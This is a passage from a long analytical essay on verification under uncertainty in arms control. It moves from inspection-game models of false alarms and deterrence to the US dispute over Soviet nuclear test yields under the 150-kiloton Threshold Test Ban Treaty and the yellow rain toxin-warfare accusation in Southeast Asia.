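The new test has lower rates of both false alarms and missed cheating. Yet a "guilty" result leaves the government exactly undecided, whereas with the old test it leaned towards guilt. A "guilty" result from the new test is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the new test also deters most of the cheats, so the government starts from a much lower base rate of cheating, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

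The government is nonetheless much better off with the new test, because there is less cheating and an "innocent" signal, which it will usually get, is now reassuring. Comparing the two systems by the certainty of their incriminating evidence would wrongly favor the old one.

The result depends on the other side knowing about the improvement. If the government had introduced the new test in secret, the party would have gone on cheating 53% of the time. Because the test would not have deterred this cheating, a "guilty" signal would have been clearer evidence, indicating a violation with 90% probability.

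O'Neill has a second example in which a better test leads to slightly more cheating, 14.3% instead of 12.5%. The new test gives far fewer false signals, so the watching government accuses more cautiously. Its rate of false accusations drops from 24% to 10%, while its chance of accusing a real cheat hardly changes. The other side cheats more because it anticipates this caution, but both governments still prefer the new test.

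O'Neill also applies the model to a flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979, which resembled a nuclear explosion over the ocean. Some people doubted that it was a test because they thought nobody would choose such a rough stretch of sea. But a state that wanted to hide a test might choose it for that reason. The model supports the sceptics, since anything that makes cheating harder makes it less likely, and the watching government should therefore ask for more evidence before it accuses. However, the model treats the rough sea only as an added difficulty. It does not allow the cheat to pick a difficult site for the sake of cover, which is what the suspicious reading of the flash supposes.

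### Do false alarms matter in surprise inspections?

*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) examines this question for nuclear plants in the European Union. In the model, an inspector makes two surprise visits during the year and a thorough stock-taking at the end, which always reveals a violation. The operator can begin cheating at the start of the year or immediately after a visit, and gains in proportion to the time before detection. Each visit can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. A false alarm harms both sides, but the inspector resolves it completely and the year's inspections continue.

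Let g be what the operator would gain from a full year of undetected cheating, b the penalty and f the cost to the operator of one false alarm. The operator has no reason to cheat if

b/g ≥ (1 + (3 − β) × α × f/g) / (3 − 2β)

Under this condition, the penalty must be worth at least a third of a year's gain if the visits are error-free, since two visits divide the year into three, and at least half if each visit misses half of all violations. False alarms enter the condition only through the product α × f/g, which Avenhaus and Krieger expect to be very small. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a cost per false alarm of a tenth of a year's gain, the product is 0.005. The required penalty then rises from 0.5 to about 0.506 of a year's gain, and the best inspection dates, which would otherwise be three and six months into the year, move forward by about two days. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude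 that planners may ignore false alarms, even if clearing them up is a nuisance.

The conclusion depends on a small product of the false-alarm rate and f, the loss from each false alarm. In the paper's numerical illustration the product is 0.1, which could mean a 20% false-alarm rate and a loss of half a year's gain each time. The required penalty is then 0.625 of a year's gain, and the visits should come earlier, by about a month and six weeks respectively. The conclusion also requires false alarms to be resolved cleanly, which the discrepancy at Tokai was not. The paper is convincing for routine alarms that somebody can clear in a few days, but not for an alarm that turns into a public accusation, where f is much larger.

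### Unknown payoffs, divided governments and uncertain punishment

All these results depend on how much each side gains and loses, and nobody has measured those values. Avenhaus and Krieger write in their book that in many applications one can estimate them only very roughly or not at all. This matters less in many of their games, because the inspector can use the same inspection plan whether or not the penalty is large enough to deter. But in several of the games with more than one inspection, Avenhaus and Krieger can guarantee this only if there are no false alarms.

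The other remedy is a safety margin. Weissenberger points out that the verifier's payoff drops sharply at the edge of the deterrence region. In the standard example, an inspector who sets the false-alarm rate at 2.4% loses about 0.005, but at 2.3% the party cheats and the loss jumps to about 0.75. Raising the rate to 5% increases the loss only to 0.01 and would deter a party whose gain from cheating was up to 1.7 times the assumed value. A rate of 10% would deter a party whose gain was up to three times the assumed value. An inspector who relies on deterrence but is unsure of the payoffs should therefore accept more false alarms than the formula requires, provided that each one does little harm.

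Choosing a detection probability for a state amounts to assuming something about its gains and losses. Even with a margin, states with different incentives would need different probabilities, which is awkward for an agency that treats its members equally. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, some IAEA administrators looked for one technical figure anyway, and the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

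The models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. In a real government, control over accusations may pass between people who would accuse on slight evidence and people who want near-proof. Suppose, in the standard example, that the two groups are equally likely to be in charge, and that the first works with a 10% false-alarm rate and the second with 0.1%. The average false-alarm rate is then about 5%, but the chance of missing a violation is 55%, and the other side gains by cheating. A government that always used a 5% rate would have a 36% chance of missing a violation, which is low enough to deter cheating. The shape of the trade-off between the two errors makes switching between thresholds worse than keeping to a middle one. Weissenberger makes the same criticism of a model by Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, in which the inspector sometimes ignores the detector at random. Such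 inconsistency is probably common, and it makes a verification system less effective than its instruments would allow.

Punishment is probably the most doubtful assumption of all. In the standard game, every detected violation brings the penalty b. Suppose instead that the penalty follows with probability r, and that otherwise the cheat keeps its gain. The deterrence condition becomes

1 − β ≥ (1 + hα) / (r × (1 + b))

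With b = 1, h = 0.5 and d = 2, the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters violations rises from 2.4% to 6.6% when r drops from 1 to 0.75. If only half of detected violations bring a penalty, no threshold deters, however good the measurements. The inspectorate usually cannot control r, and under a treaty between two states the injured party has to find a penalty it is willing to carry out. Weissenberger mentions the political difficulty of punishing violations as one reason specialists around 1990 were turning from strict enforcement to confidence-building and dispute settlement.

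## Soviet nuclear tests and the limits of seismic measurement, 1963 to 1990

US experts disagreed for years about how reliably seismographs could monitor Soviet nuclear tests, and the government made a public accusation while they were still arguing. Inspection games, by contrast, assume that both sides know how reliable the monitoring is.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks on banning all nuclear tests in 1958. Underground tests were the obstacle, because seismographs record earthquakes as well as explosions and seismologists could not always tell them apart. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, technical experts expected a good network to identify at least 90% of five-kiloton events, but the unidentified ones might still prompt as many as 100 demands for on-site inspection a year.

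The Soviet government said that inspectors would be spies, so negotiators bargained over a yearly quota of inspections. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records a Soviet offer of three inspections in 1960, against an American proposal of 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in 1961 and later returned to two or three. The United States came down to 12, then 10 and, by February 1963, seven. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner told Kennedy that the talks were at a complete impasse. The administration had considered five or six inspections, but he saw no evidence that the Soviet Union would accept that either.

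How many inspections to allow each year was a political judgment about how much risk to accept, and statistics alone could not settle it. Suppose that 100 events a year remain unexplained, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors pick sites at random. A quota of three inspections then gives a 14% chance of reaching at least one test, and a quota of seven gives a 31% chance. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious events first, but either quota would still leave more than 90 events unchecked.

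Better seismology would have improved the chance of finding a test more than the four disputed inspections would have. If it had left only 20 events unexplained, including the same five tests, three inspections would have had a 60% chance of reaching at least one test. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that progress in detection had already made the American position look unwarranted. In August the three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

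### A limit of 150 kilotons

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs around the world could easily detect and identify an explosion of that size, so the only difficulty was measuring its yield.

The 150-kiloton test limit had little to do with measurement. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993) in *The Politics of Verification*, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Van der Vink and Paine argue in the article for a complete test ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

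Both sides began observing the limit in 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about them.

### From magnitude to yield

To estimate a yield, seismologists measure the P waves, which arrive first, at many stations and average the results into a magnitude. They then use the formula

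magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

with the yield in kilotons and the logarithm to base 10. They find a and b from explosions of known yield, which for American analysts meant mostly tests in Nevada and a few French ones in the Sahara.

The value of a depends on the test site. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress that van der Vink directed, put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

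That sounds small, but the scale is logarithmic. Take b = 0.75, with a = 4.45 for Semipalatinsk and 4.05 for Nevada. A Soviet test of magnitude 6.1 has log(yield) = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, which is about 158 kilotons. An analyst who uses the Nevada constant gets about 540:

| Correction for the site | a | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.05 | 540 kt |
| 0.2 | 4.25 | 290 kt |
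| 0.4 | 4.45 | 158 kt |

These are round, illustrative values, since the constants the government used were secret. An American test called Longshot had shown the effect as early as 1965. It had a yield of 80 kilotons and took place on an Alaskan island, but the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Surface waves offer a check on yields estimated from P waves, because they mostly bypass the hot rock. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) compared P waves and surface waves from 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.35 made the two estimates agree for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic site, and a correction of 0.45 did so for Semipalatinsk.

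### How caution produced an accusation

In 1976 the Air Force office that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the yield formula needed a site correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. Evernden and Marsh put the recommended correction at 0.2 and complain that the government never explained it.

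A government may reasonably prefer false alarms to missed violations, but it should express that preference when it sets the alarm threshold. The panel instead built the preference into the measurement. In the example, if the true difference between the sites is 0.4 and the correction is 0.2, every Soviet yield is overestimated by a factor of 1.85. A legal 150-kiloton test is then estimated at about 277 kilotons, and any test above 81 kilotons will probably appear to break the limit. Anyone who treated these figures as best estimates and then allowed for error again would be applying the same caution twice.

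The Reagan administration made the charge public. Its first report on Soviet violations, sent to Congress in January 1984, included the threshold treaty among seven charges. Pike and Rich (1984) criticised the report for the Federation of American Scientists. In a March 1987 report, the president repeated that the Soviet Union "has likely violated" the treaty, a weaker finding than he made on several other agreements (Reagan Library, 1987).

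### What a factor of two means

Even with the right site correction, random errors are about equally likely to raise or lower a reading, so a test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit will read above it about half the time. Officials in the 1980s described seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings from a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, with errors of this size, 20 tests at the limit would have a 92% chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more.

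A Defense Department witness told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability", a yield as high as 300. But a 300-kiloton test would have only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, so cheating was harder than the testimony made it sound. The Office of Technology Assessment put the chance of three such tests in a row all measuring that low at roughly one in 64,000.

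That last figure holds only if the errors are independent. If the site correction is too large, the yield estimates for all the tests will be too low, and repeated tests will reveal cheating much more slowly. The office recognised that a cheat could exploit such a systematic error. It proposed calibration, in which the two sides measure a few explosions of known yield at each site. The treaty already provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify because the measurements were too uncertain. The exchange took place in 1988.

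The office estimated that combining several types of seismic wave would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.5, and that calibration would bring it down to 1.3. If the government accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each test at the limit, the effect is large:

| Uncertainty factor | Alarm threshold | Chance of an alarm, 200-kt test | Chance of an alarm, 300-kt test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
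| 2 | 268 kt | 20% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 211 kt | 40% | 96% |
| 1.3 | 187 kt | 69% | over 99% |

The Office of Technology Assessment compared checking compliance by seismic measurement to using a police radar gun, and suggested that a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would show a likely violation. That threshold is about right for a calibrated test site. Where estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, however, more than a quarter of legal tests at the 150-kiloton limit would read above 185 kilotons.

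### The accusers' best case

Some of the evidence did suggest Soviet cheating. The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976, which means more than a tripling of yield in the example formula. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that Soviet yields had nearly doubled within a year of the American decision to lower its estimates. On this reading, the Soviet Union noticed the change in the alarm threshold and raised its yields in response, much as the cheat does in an inspection game.

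There are innocent explanations for the rise. A similar one had occurred at Semipalatinsk in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have been moving its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. It also later offered to let American scientists calibrate the site. A government that had been cheating would have had good reason not to make that offer, because calibration would have improved estimates of its past tests as well as future ones.

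Even with their full site correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh, two critics of the accusation, found that the five largest recent tests averaged about 175 kilotons. The random error in that average was only 5 to 10 kilotons, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the excess over the 150-kiloton limit. But an error of about 0.05 in the site correction would account for all of it, and they thought that the type of rock or a slight fault in the formula might do so too. The Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests.

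So the evidence was consistent with a few tests somewhat over the limit, and the allowance for slight breaches might have covered some of them. It gave little support to officials' warnings of 300-kiloton tests.

### Who believed the charge

Experts within the government also cast doubt on the charge. Livermore, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, was among the first to study the whole pattern of Soviet tests statistically. Its head of treaty verification, Milo Nordyke, told the Senate in February 1987 that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Government panels of seismologists had repeatedly recommended a larger site correction, and the official figure had risen several times. A Defense Intelligence Agency review panel concluded that seismic evidence was the most reliable guide to Soviet yields, so it is hard to see how other evidence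 could have sustained the charge without it.

In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment reached the same view as Livermore. With a low site correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Assuming the United States was complying, the method produced false alarms at roughly the rate needed to explain the Soviet readings.

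The administration kept to its finding. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating," he added. But measurements too poor to establish compliance could not establish a violation either. They left the probability of a violation unchanged, so Burns's conclusion rested mainly on what he already believed about the Soviet Union.

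Van der Vink and Paine think the real aim was to delay a complete test ban, and they cite a former Pentagon official who said some of his colleagues valued long technical arguments for that reason. This may well explain why the charge lasted so long, but it does not explain the low correction of 1977, which came from a scientific panel under a president who wanted a complete ban.

### The Joint Verification Experiment and the 1990 protocol

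President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismographs with CORRTEX, a method that requires access to the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. Officials claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismographs could do as well at a calibrated site, but officials called its report flawed without giving Congress any technical evidence.

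In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its explosions on site. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX, the administration's preferred instrument, measured the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department said the explosion was within the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismographs had measured it at 140 kilotons. CORRTEX had apparently raised a false alarm against the United States, though its readings were well within the method's stated uncertainty.

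The Soviet test took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, cites a newspaper report that the American on-site measurement gave 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. His formula for the site, with a = 4.48 and b = 0.79, gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for such an explosion, the same as in the worked example. There, the Nevada constant gave a yield of 540 kilotons, and even the corrected constants gave 158, about a third too high.

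Soviet scientists then published the yields of many older tests. Sykes used them in his formula, but he got almost the same line when he left them out. The three largest were at Shagan River, the part of the site where the Soviet Union held its biggest tests after 1976, and they fell very close to the line fitted without the published yields after he corrected for their exact positions. His estimates were also within about 15% of those of Ringdal and Marshall (1989), who had calibrated the site differently. He estimated that the largest underground explosion in that area was 193 kilotons, in July 1973, before the treaty existed. That rules out later tests there of 300 kilotons, but not tests slightly above 150. The American government kept the official results of the joint experiment secret, along with the yields of five earlier tests that the Soviet Union had disclosed to it.

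In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that past evidence had suggested that a number of tests exceeded the limit. Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June. It gave each side the right to use CORRTEX or a similar on-site method, as well as seismographs, to measure the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September. The treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

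## Yellow rain: the accusation of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia

The January 1984 report that accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the nuclear test limit also accused it of helping its allies wage toxin warfare in Laos and Cambodia. In the dispute over the test limit, seismologists had a formula and a long series of recorded explosions to argue about. The toxin charge rested on refugees' accounts, yellow spots on leaves and chemical tests for traces of poison, and nobody knew how often any of these would falsely indicate an attack.

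The accusation concerned two treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making, stockpiling or transferring weapons made from germs or natural poisons, but it set up no inspectorate.

### From refugee reports to the Berlin speech

During the Vietnam War, the CIA recruited an army among the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands. After the communist victory in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese forces attacked those who kept fighting, and thousands of Hmong fled to camps in Thailand. Some refugees said aircraft had poisoned their villages. Similar reports came from Cambodia after Vietnam invaded in 1978, mostly from soldiers of the deposed Khmer Rouge, and from Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of 1979.

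American officials first treated these stories as leads to investigate. In its first telegram on the subject, from September 1978, the Bangkok embassy called them "raw information rather than confirmed fact" (quoted in Meselson and Robinson 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). The Carter administration sent interviewers and protested privately to the three governments concerned. According to Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, it went public only after all three had rejected the charge, then published a compendium of reports and helped start a United Nations investigation.

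In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in US Army medical intelligence, suggested that the reported symptoms matched those caused by trichothecenes, a family of poisons made by moulds that grow on grain. Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota tested a leaf and stem from Cambodia and found three trichothecenes. On 13 September the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of toxins that were "not indigenous to the region".

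Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, used declassified documents to show that this single, unconfirmed analysis was all the laboratory evidence he had. A Thai officer had supplied the leaf, which reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water and walking through a strange smell. The soldiers had seen no spraying or chemical shells. An embassy doctor who examined patients blamed malaria or other natural diseases, and perhaps battle fatigue.

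Watson and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish before anyone had repeated the test, and agreed only when the State Department told them the news would break anyway. Richard Burt, who ran the department's politico-military bureau, advised Haig to keep the finding from the press for a few days to secure "the maximum impact". NZPA's *U.S. says it has chemical proof of poison warfare* reported that by November Burt was telling Congress there was chemical proof from Laos too.

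The claims grew firmer over the next year. An intelligence estimate of February 1982, since released by the CIA, stated that analysts had "positively identified" trichothecenes and that chemical attacks had killed thousands of Hmong. In March, Haig (1982) gave Congress a public version, *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*. In November, his successor, Shultz (1982), added blood and tissue results in *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan: An Update*. Together the two reports list about 400 alleged attacks in Southeast Asia.

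The UN's experts, whom Laos and Vietnam had refused to admit, were more cautious. According to a telegram from the U.S. Mission to the United Nations, they concluded that they could not say anyone had proved the allegations, but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. From 1984 the president's compliance reports repeated the American charge. The 1987 report used the word "likely" in its charge about nuclear tests but did not use the word in this one.

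### The witnesses

Until late 1983, interviewers spoke almost entirely to people who had already said they had witnessed an attack. Hmong interpreters chose the refugees for the Army team that visited in 1979. The team's questionnaire began with questions about the refugees' health "prior to this incident" and where they were when it happened. Tucker adds that former officers of the Hmong army ran the camps, and that refugees hoping for asylum had reason to tell Americans what they seemed to want to hear. Interviews arranged this way could hardly produce evidence that no attacks had occurred.

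A joint team from the Defense and State Departments arrived in November 1983 and began to cross-check witnesses' accounts. One man had earlier described seeing attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have done so while fighting in a distant jungle, he said he had heard about them from others. A resistance leader who had spent eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain around which most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, had seen no sign of one. Three families who had lived ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months.

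The dates matter because Haig had claimed in his report that intelligence confirmed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. If a witness cannot date an event to within a season, a match with military activity on a particular day is weak evidence. After two years the team told Washington that the information from Laos was still "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. That judgment became public only through freedom-of-information requests.

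The symptoms people reported also did not match the pattern officials had described. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin went through the records of 217 interviews and found that only 8% of the people mentioned bloody vomiting and 21% mentioned rashes or blisters. Just five described all the symptoms in Haig's report.

### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined some of the yellow material under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American laboratories had held such samples since 1979 without noticing this. According to Meselson and Robinson, scientists in several countries examined at least 100 samples, and every one consisted mainly of pollen.

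American officials revised their theory to include the pollen. In November 1982 Watson explained that once the spray had dried, people would kick up the pollen dust and inhale the toxin with it. But the dried spots did not tend to turn into dust. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, then found that the pollen came from Southeast Asian plants and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on the same leaf. It is hard to see how or why the Soviets would have manufactured such a product.

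Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, called a meeting of government and university experts in April 1983. As it ended, one of them suggested asking Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley thought the spots were bee faeces. This would explain why the pollen was mixed and why the grains were empty husks, like those a bee excretes after digesting the contents.

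Nobody yet knew whether Asian honeybees defecated together in showers that people could mistake for a spray. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and Pongthep Akratanakul, a Thai bee specialist, saw it happen near Chiang Mai in northern Thailand. Large numbers of bees left their nests, flew too high for anyone to see them easily, and dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots on an acre or more over several minutes. A month later the government's team saw similar showers, one of which fell on its doctor. Some refugees who were shown bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison. Chinese villagers had made the same mistake in 1976 and also called it "yellow rain", but university scientists who investigated found that nobody was ill.

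Bee faeces explain the yellow samples very well. This greatly weakens the testimony, because people who said they had watched poison fall had handed in bee faeces as the poison. It does not rule out a chemical attack somewhere else.

### The laboratories

Any trichothecenes in the samples would still have needed an explanation. Mirocha's laboratory and another at Rutgers University reported them in six environmental samples and in the blood, urine or tissue of about 20 people. Government laboratories found no trichothecenes in the samples they tested. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples, Porton Down tested about 50, plus 20 samples of blood and other biological material, and Sweden's defence research institute tested about 50. French scientists had no positive results either.

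Supporters of the charge replied that most of these were different samples, and that the toxins in them had decayed in storage. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes on leaves disappear in less than a week. But the Army and Porton Down had also tested portions of the sample in which Minnesota had reported the most toxin, 143 parts per million of one called T-2. They found none, although their methods should have detected a few parts per million. The sample was already seven months old when it reached Minnesota, so if decay explains why the later tests found none, it is odd that so much had survived until then. Even at 143 parts per million, a person would have had to swallow about 245 grams of the yellow material to reach the lethal oral dose of T-2, which Tucker gives as about 35 milligrams.

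Contamination is a more likely explanation. In the previous four years, Mirocha's group had published more than 20 papers on work with large amounts of the same toxins, and residue on glassware can show up in a test for trace amounts. Porton Down and the Army found that they needed new glassware for every analysis.

The timing also casts doubt on the blood results. Refugees reached Thailand weeks after the alleged attacks, but when Army scientists injected monkeys with T-2, its breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about the first six hours. A positive result after several weeks therefore points to more recent exposure, such as from mouldy food, or to a laboratory error.

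### How many positives should there have been anyway?

Haig said the toxins did not occur in the region, but nobody had done surveys to show how many people there would test positive without an attack.

Those who made the accusation also cited controls, which were samples from people and places with no reported attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Poison War* repeated the official claim that there were no trichothecenes in blood from unexposed people of similar age and background, or in local soil, water and crops. Tissue from a dead Cambodian soldier tested positive at both university laboratories. Before accepting a result, Army medical intelligence wanted to find both T-2 and its breakdown product in more than one specimen. For some laboratories, it also required a second laboratory to confirm the result in a blind test.

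Later findings undermined the claim that unexposed people always tested negative. Canadian investigators took blood from 270 people in Thailand and found trichothecenes in five who had not been near an alleged attack. They also found a toxin-producing mould on a leaf from a Thai village where yellow spots had appeared but nobody had fallen ill. In 1987 British scientists reported the toxins in Thai food crops. Watson objected that the Canadian controls were a poor comparison for highland villagers because they were soldiers in Bangkok who ate refrigerated food, in which moulds can produce T-2. The objection is fair, but Tucker notes that the government had not checked whether its own controls ate the same food as the alleged victims.

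A more damaging internal report, from April 1987, listed Minnesota's results for 146 people identified as controls, of whom 24 had tested positive, and concluded that the blood and urine samples could not serve as evidence of toxin warfare. But Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed more than 8,000 pages of declassified documents, counted 26 positives among 146 alleged victims, and wrote that every control was negative. The figures are so similar that the two accounts may describe some of the same people under different labels.

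The strength of the blood evidence depends heavily on which account of the controls is right. With 26 positives among 146 alleged victims, or 18%, the likelihood ratio of a positive result would be:

| Source of the rate among people not exposed | Rate of positives | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official claim | 0% | no upper limit |
| Canadian survey | about 2% | about 10 |
| Internal report of 1987 | 16% | about 1.1 |

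These comparisons are rough because the laboratories and methods differed. But if the last row applies, a positive test provides almost no evidence, and Haig could not have known in September 1981 which row applied.

Meselson also changed his explanation. He first proposed that villagers had eaten mouldy food in the same season as the bee showers and had connected the two. He and his colleagues later concluded that most of the positive results were probably errors. Both explanations could be true, but mouldy food would then account for only the few positive results that were not errors.

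### Patients and munitions

Doctors who examined supposed victims found no clear case of chemical poisoning, apart from possible effects of tear gas. Meselson and Robinson report that the joint team investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 without finding medical confirmation of any. The patients had inhaled smoke or suffered from blast, heat or exhaustion. A general in one of the Cambodian forces fighting the Vietnamese said the blast from large shells could make his men vomit blood.

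Nobody recovered a chemical munition, although more than half of the 60 interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets. Some of the attacks would have required tons of toxin to kill as many people as described, so they should have left many spent and unexploded rockets on the ground. The Hmong brought many yellow leaves to Thailand but no rockets. Haig's best military witness, a Laotian pilot who had defected, "surmised" that the coloured smoke from his rockets was poison. An American pilot who re-interviewed him thought this very unlikely. A retired CIA officer later wrote that he and his colleagues had debriefed hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers without hearing of anything like yellow rain.

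### What bee faeces do not explain

Gary Crocker, who led the State Department's inquiry, never accepted the explanation that yellow rain was bee droppings. In a 2012 interview, excerpted by Zadrozny for an oral history project, he argued that victims from three countries could not have coordinated their stories. He also pointed out that a television crew had filmed the collection of a blood sample that later tested positive. The footage helps answer doubts about where the sample came from, but not about the laboratory's analysis.

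Katz and Singer make the fullest case for an attack. They collected details of 766 alleged incidents. About a quarter involved no aircraft, and 69 took place in Afghanistan, where nobody has reported bee showers. Some samples with T-2 contained no pollen. Refugees also described dying animals and withered crops. Between 1979 and 1982, their reports agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60% of the time. Katz and Singer also think the interviews from before 1983 are more reliable, because refugees later learned what they could gain by claiming to be victims.

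They divided the evidence into 12 blocks and graded each for reliability and for how strongly it supported three explanations. Deliberate attack scored an average of 7.6, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3.0. They concluded that somebody had used chemical or toxin weapons, but could not identify the agent, the purpose or the party responsible.

The scores are less persuasive than they look. The attack data, the Hmong interviews and much of the press coverage come from the same refugees, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. None of the explanations scored allows for laboratory error. The critics' account combines bees, disease, battle injuries and rumour, but the scoring treats natural causes and mistaken belief as competing explanations. The 60% agreement also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. One Hmong woman told the joint team that planes flew over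 her village every two or three days. If that was typical, a date picked at random would match a flight 33 to 50% of the time, and more often if analysts allowed a day's leeway.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Katz disclosed that she was a consultant to the State Department's office for biological weapons. Meselson dismissed one of her chapters as having "little factual basis" in a note that Cunnion passed on to colleagues in *The Yellow Rain* (2007). But their conclusions are closer than this suggests. Meselson and Robinson accept that the attackers may have used tear gas and similar agents, and Tucker cites a 1969 American military memorandum on four incidents in which communist forces in Vietnam seemed to have used an unknown incapacitating chemical. Some use of irritants in Laos is quite possible, but very little evidence still supports Haig's specific charge that the poison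 was a Soviet-supplied trichothecene.

The United States has never withdrawn its charge that toxin weapons were used in Laos and Cambodia. In 1991, however, Robert Gates, then the nominee to run the CIA, told the Senate that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been false.

### The damage

Pugwash (1982), an international movement of scientists from East and West, reported that UN talks on banning chemical weapons were making little progress, largely because of the yellow rain accusation. Most governments that ran their own investigations kept their findings quiet, partly for fear of harming other negotiations. Britain, France and Canada publicly backed the United States. Porton Down went on finding nothing, but the British government did not tell Parliament until May 1986.

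The accusation came at an especially bad time for the Biological Weapons Convention, because the Soviet Union really was violating it with a huge secret programme, although there is no evidence that the programme included trichothecenes. Yellow rain gave critics good reason to doubt American evidence on other charges, including the correct one about an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. Scientists at the Army's own chemical centre wrote in 1994 that the inquiry was "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation".

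The episode also harmed the Hmong. They had fled a real military campaign, and many had lost relatives. Officials had made them the chief witnesses to one particular poison, so when that claim failed, they looked like liars or simpletons. The joint team had been more careful, telling Washington that the question was whether the refugees' reports were accurate, not whether they were lying. Decades later, American radio presenters were still cross-examining a Hmong survivor and his niece and dismissing his account as hearsay.

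### How much proof, and for what?

Defenders of the accusation argued that waiting would have led to deaths. In a 1983 debate printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union?*, Schwartzstein, a State Department official, said that asking for a few more years of tests does not stop chemical warfare. Douglas Feith, who had served in the Reagan administration, told Tucker that "the world is not a courtroom". He thought the evidence was perhaps too weak to convict but strong enough to justify expressing concern publicly.

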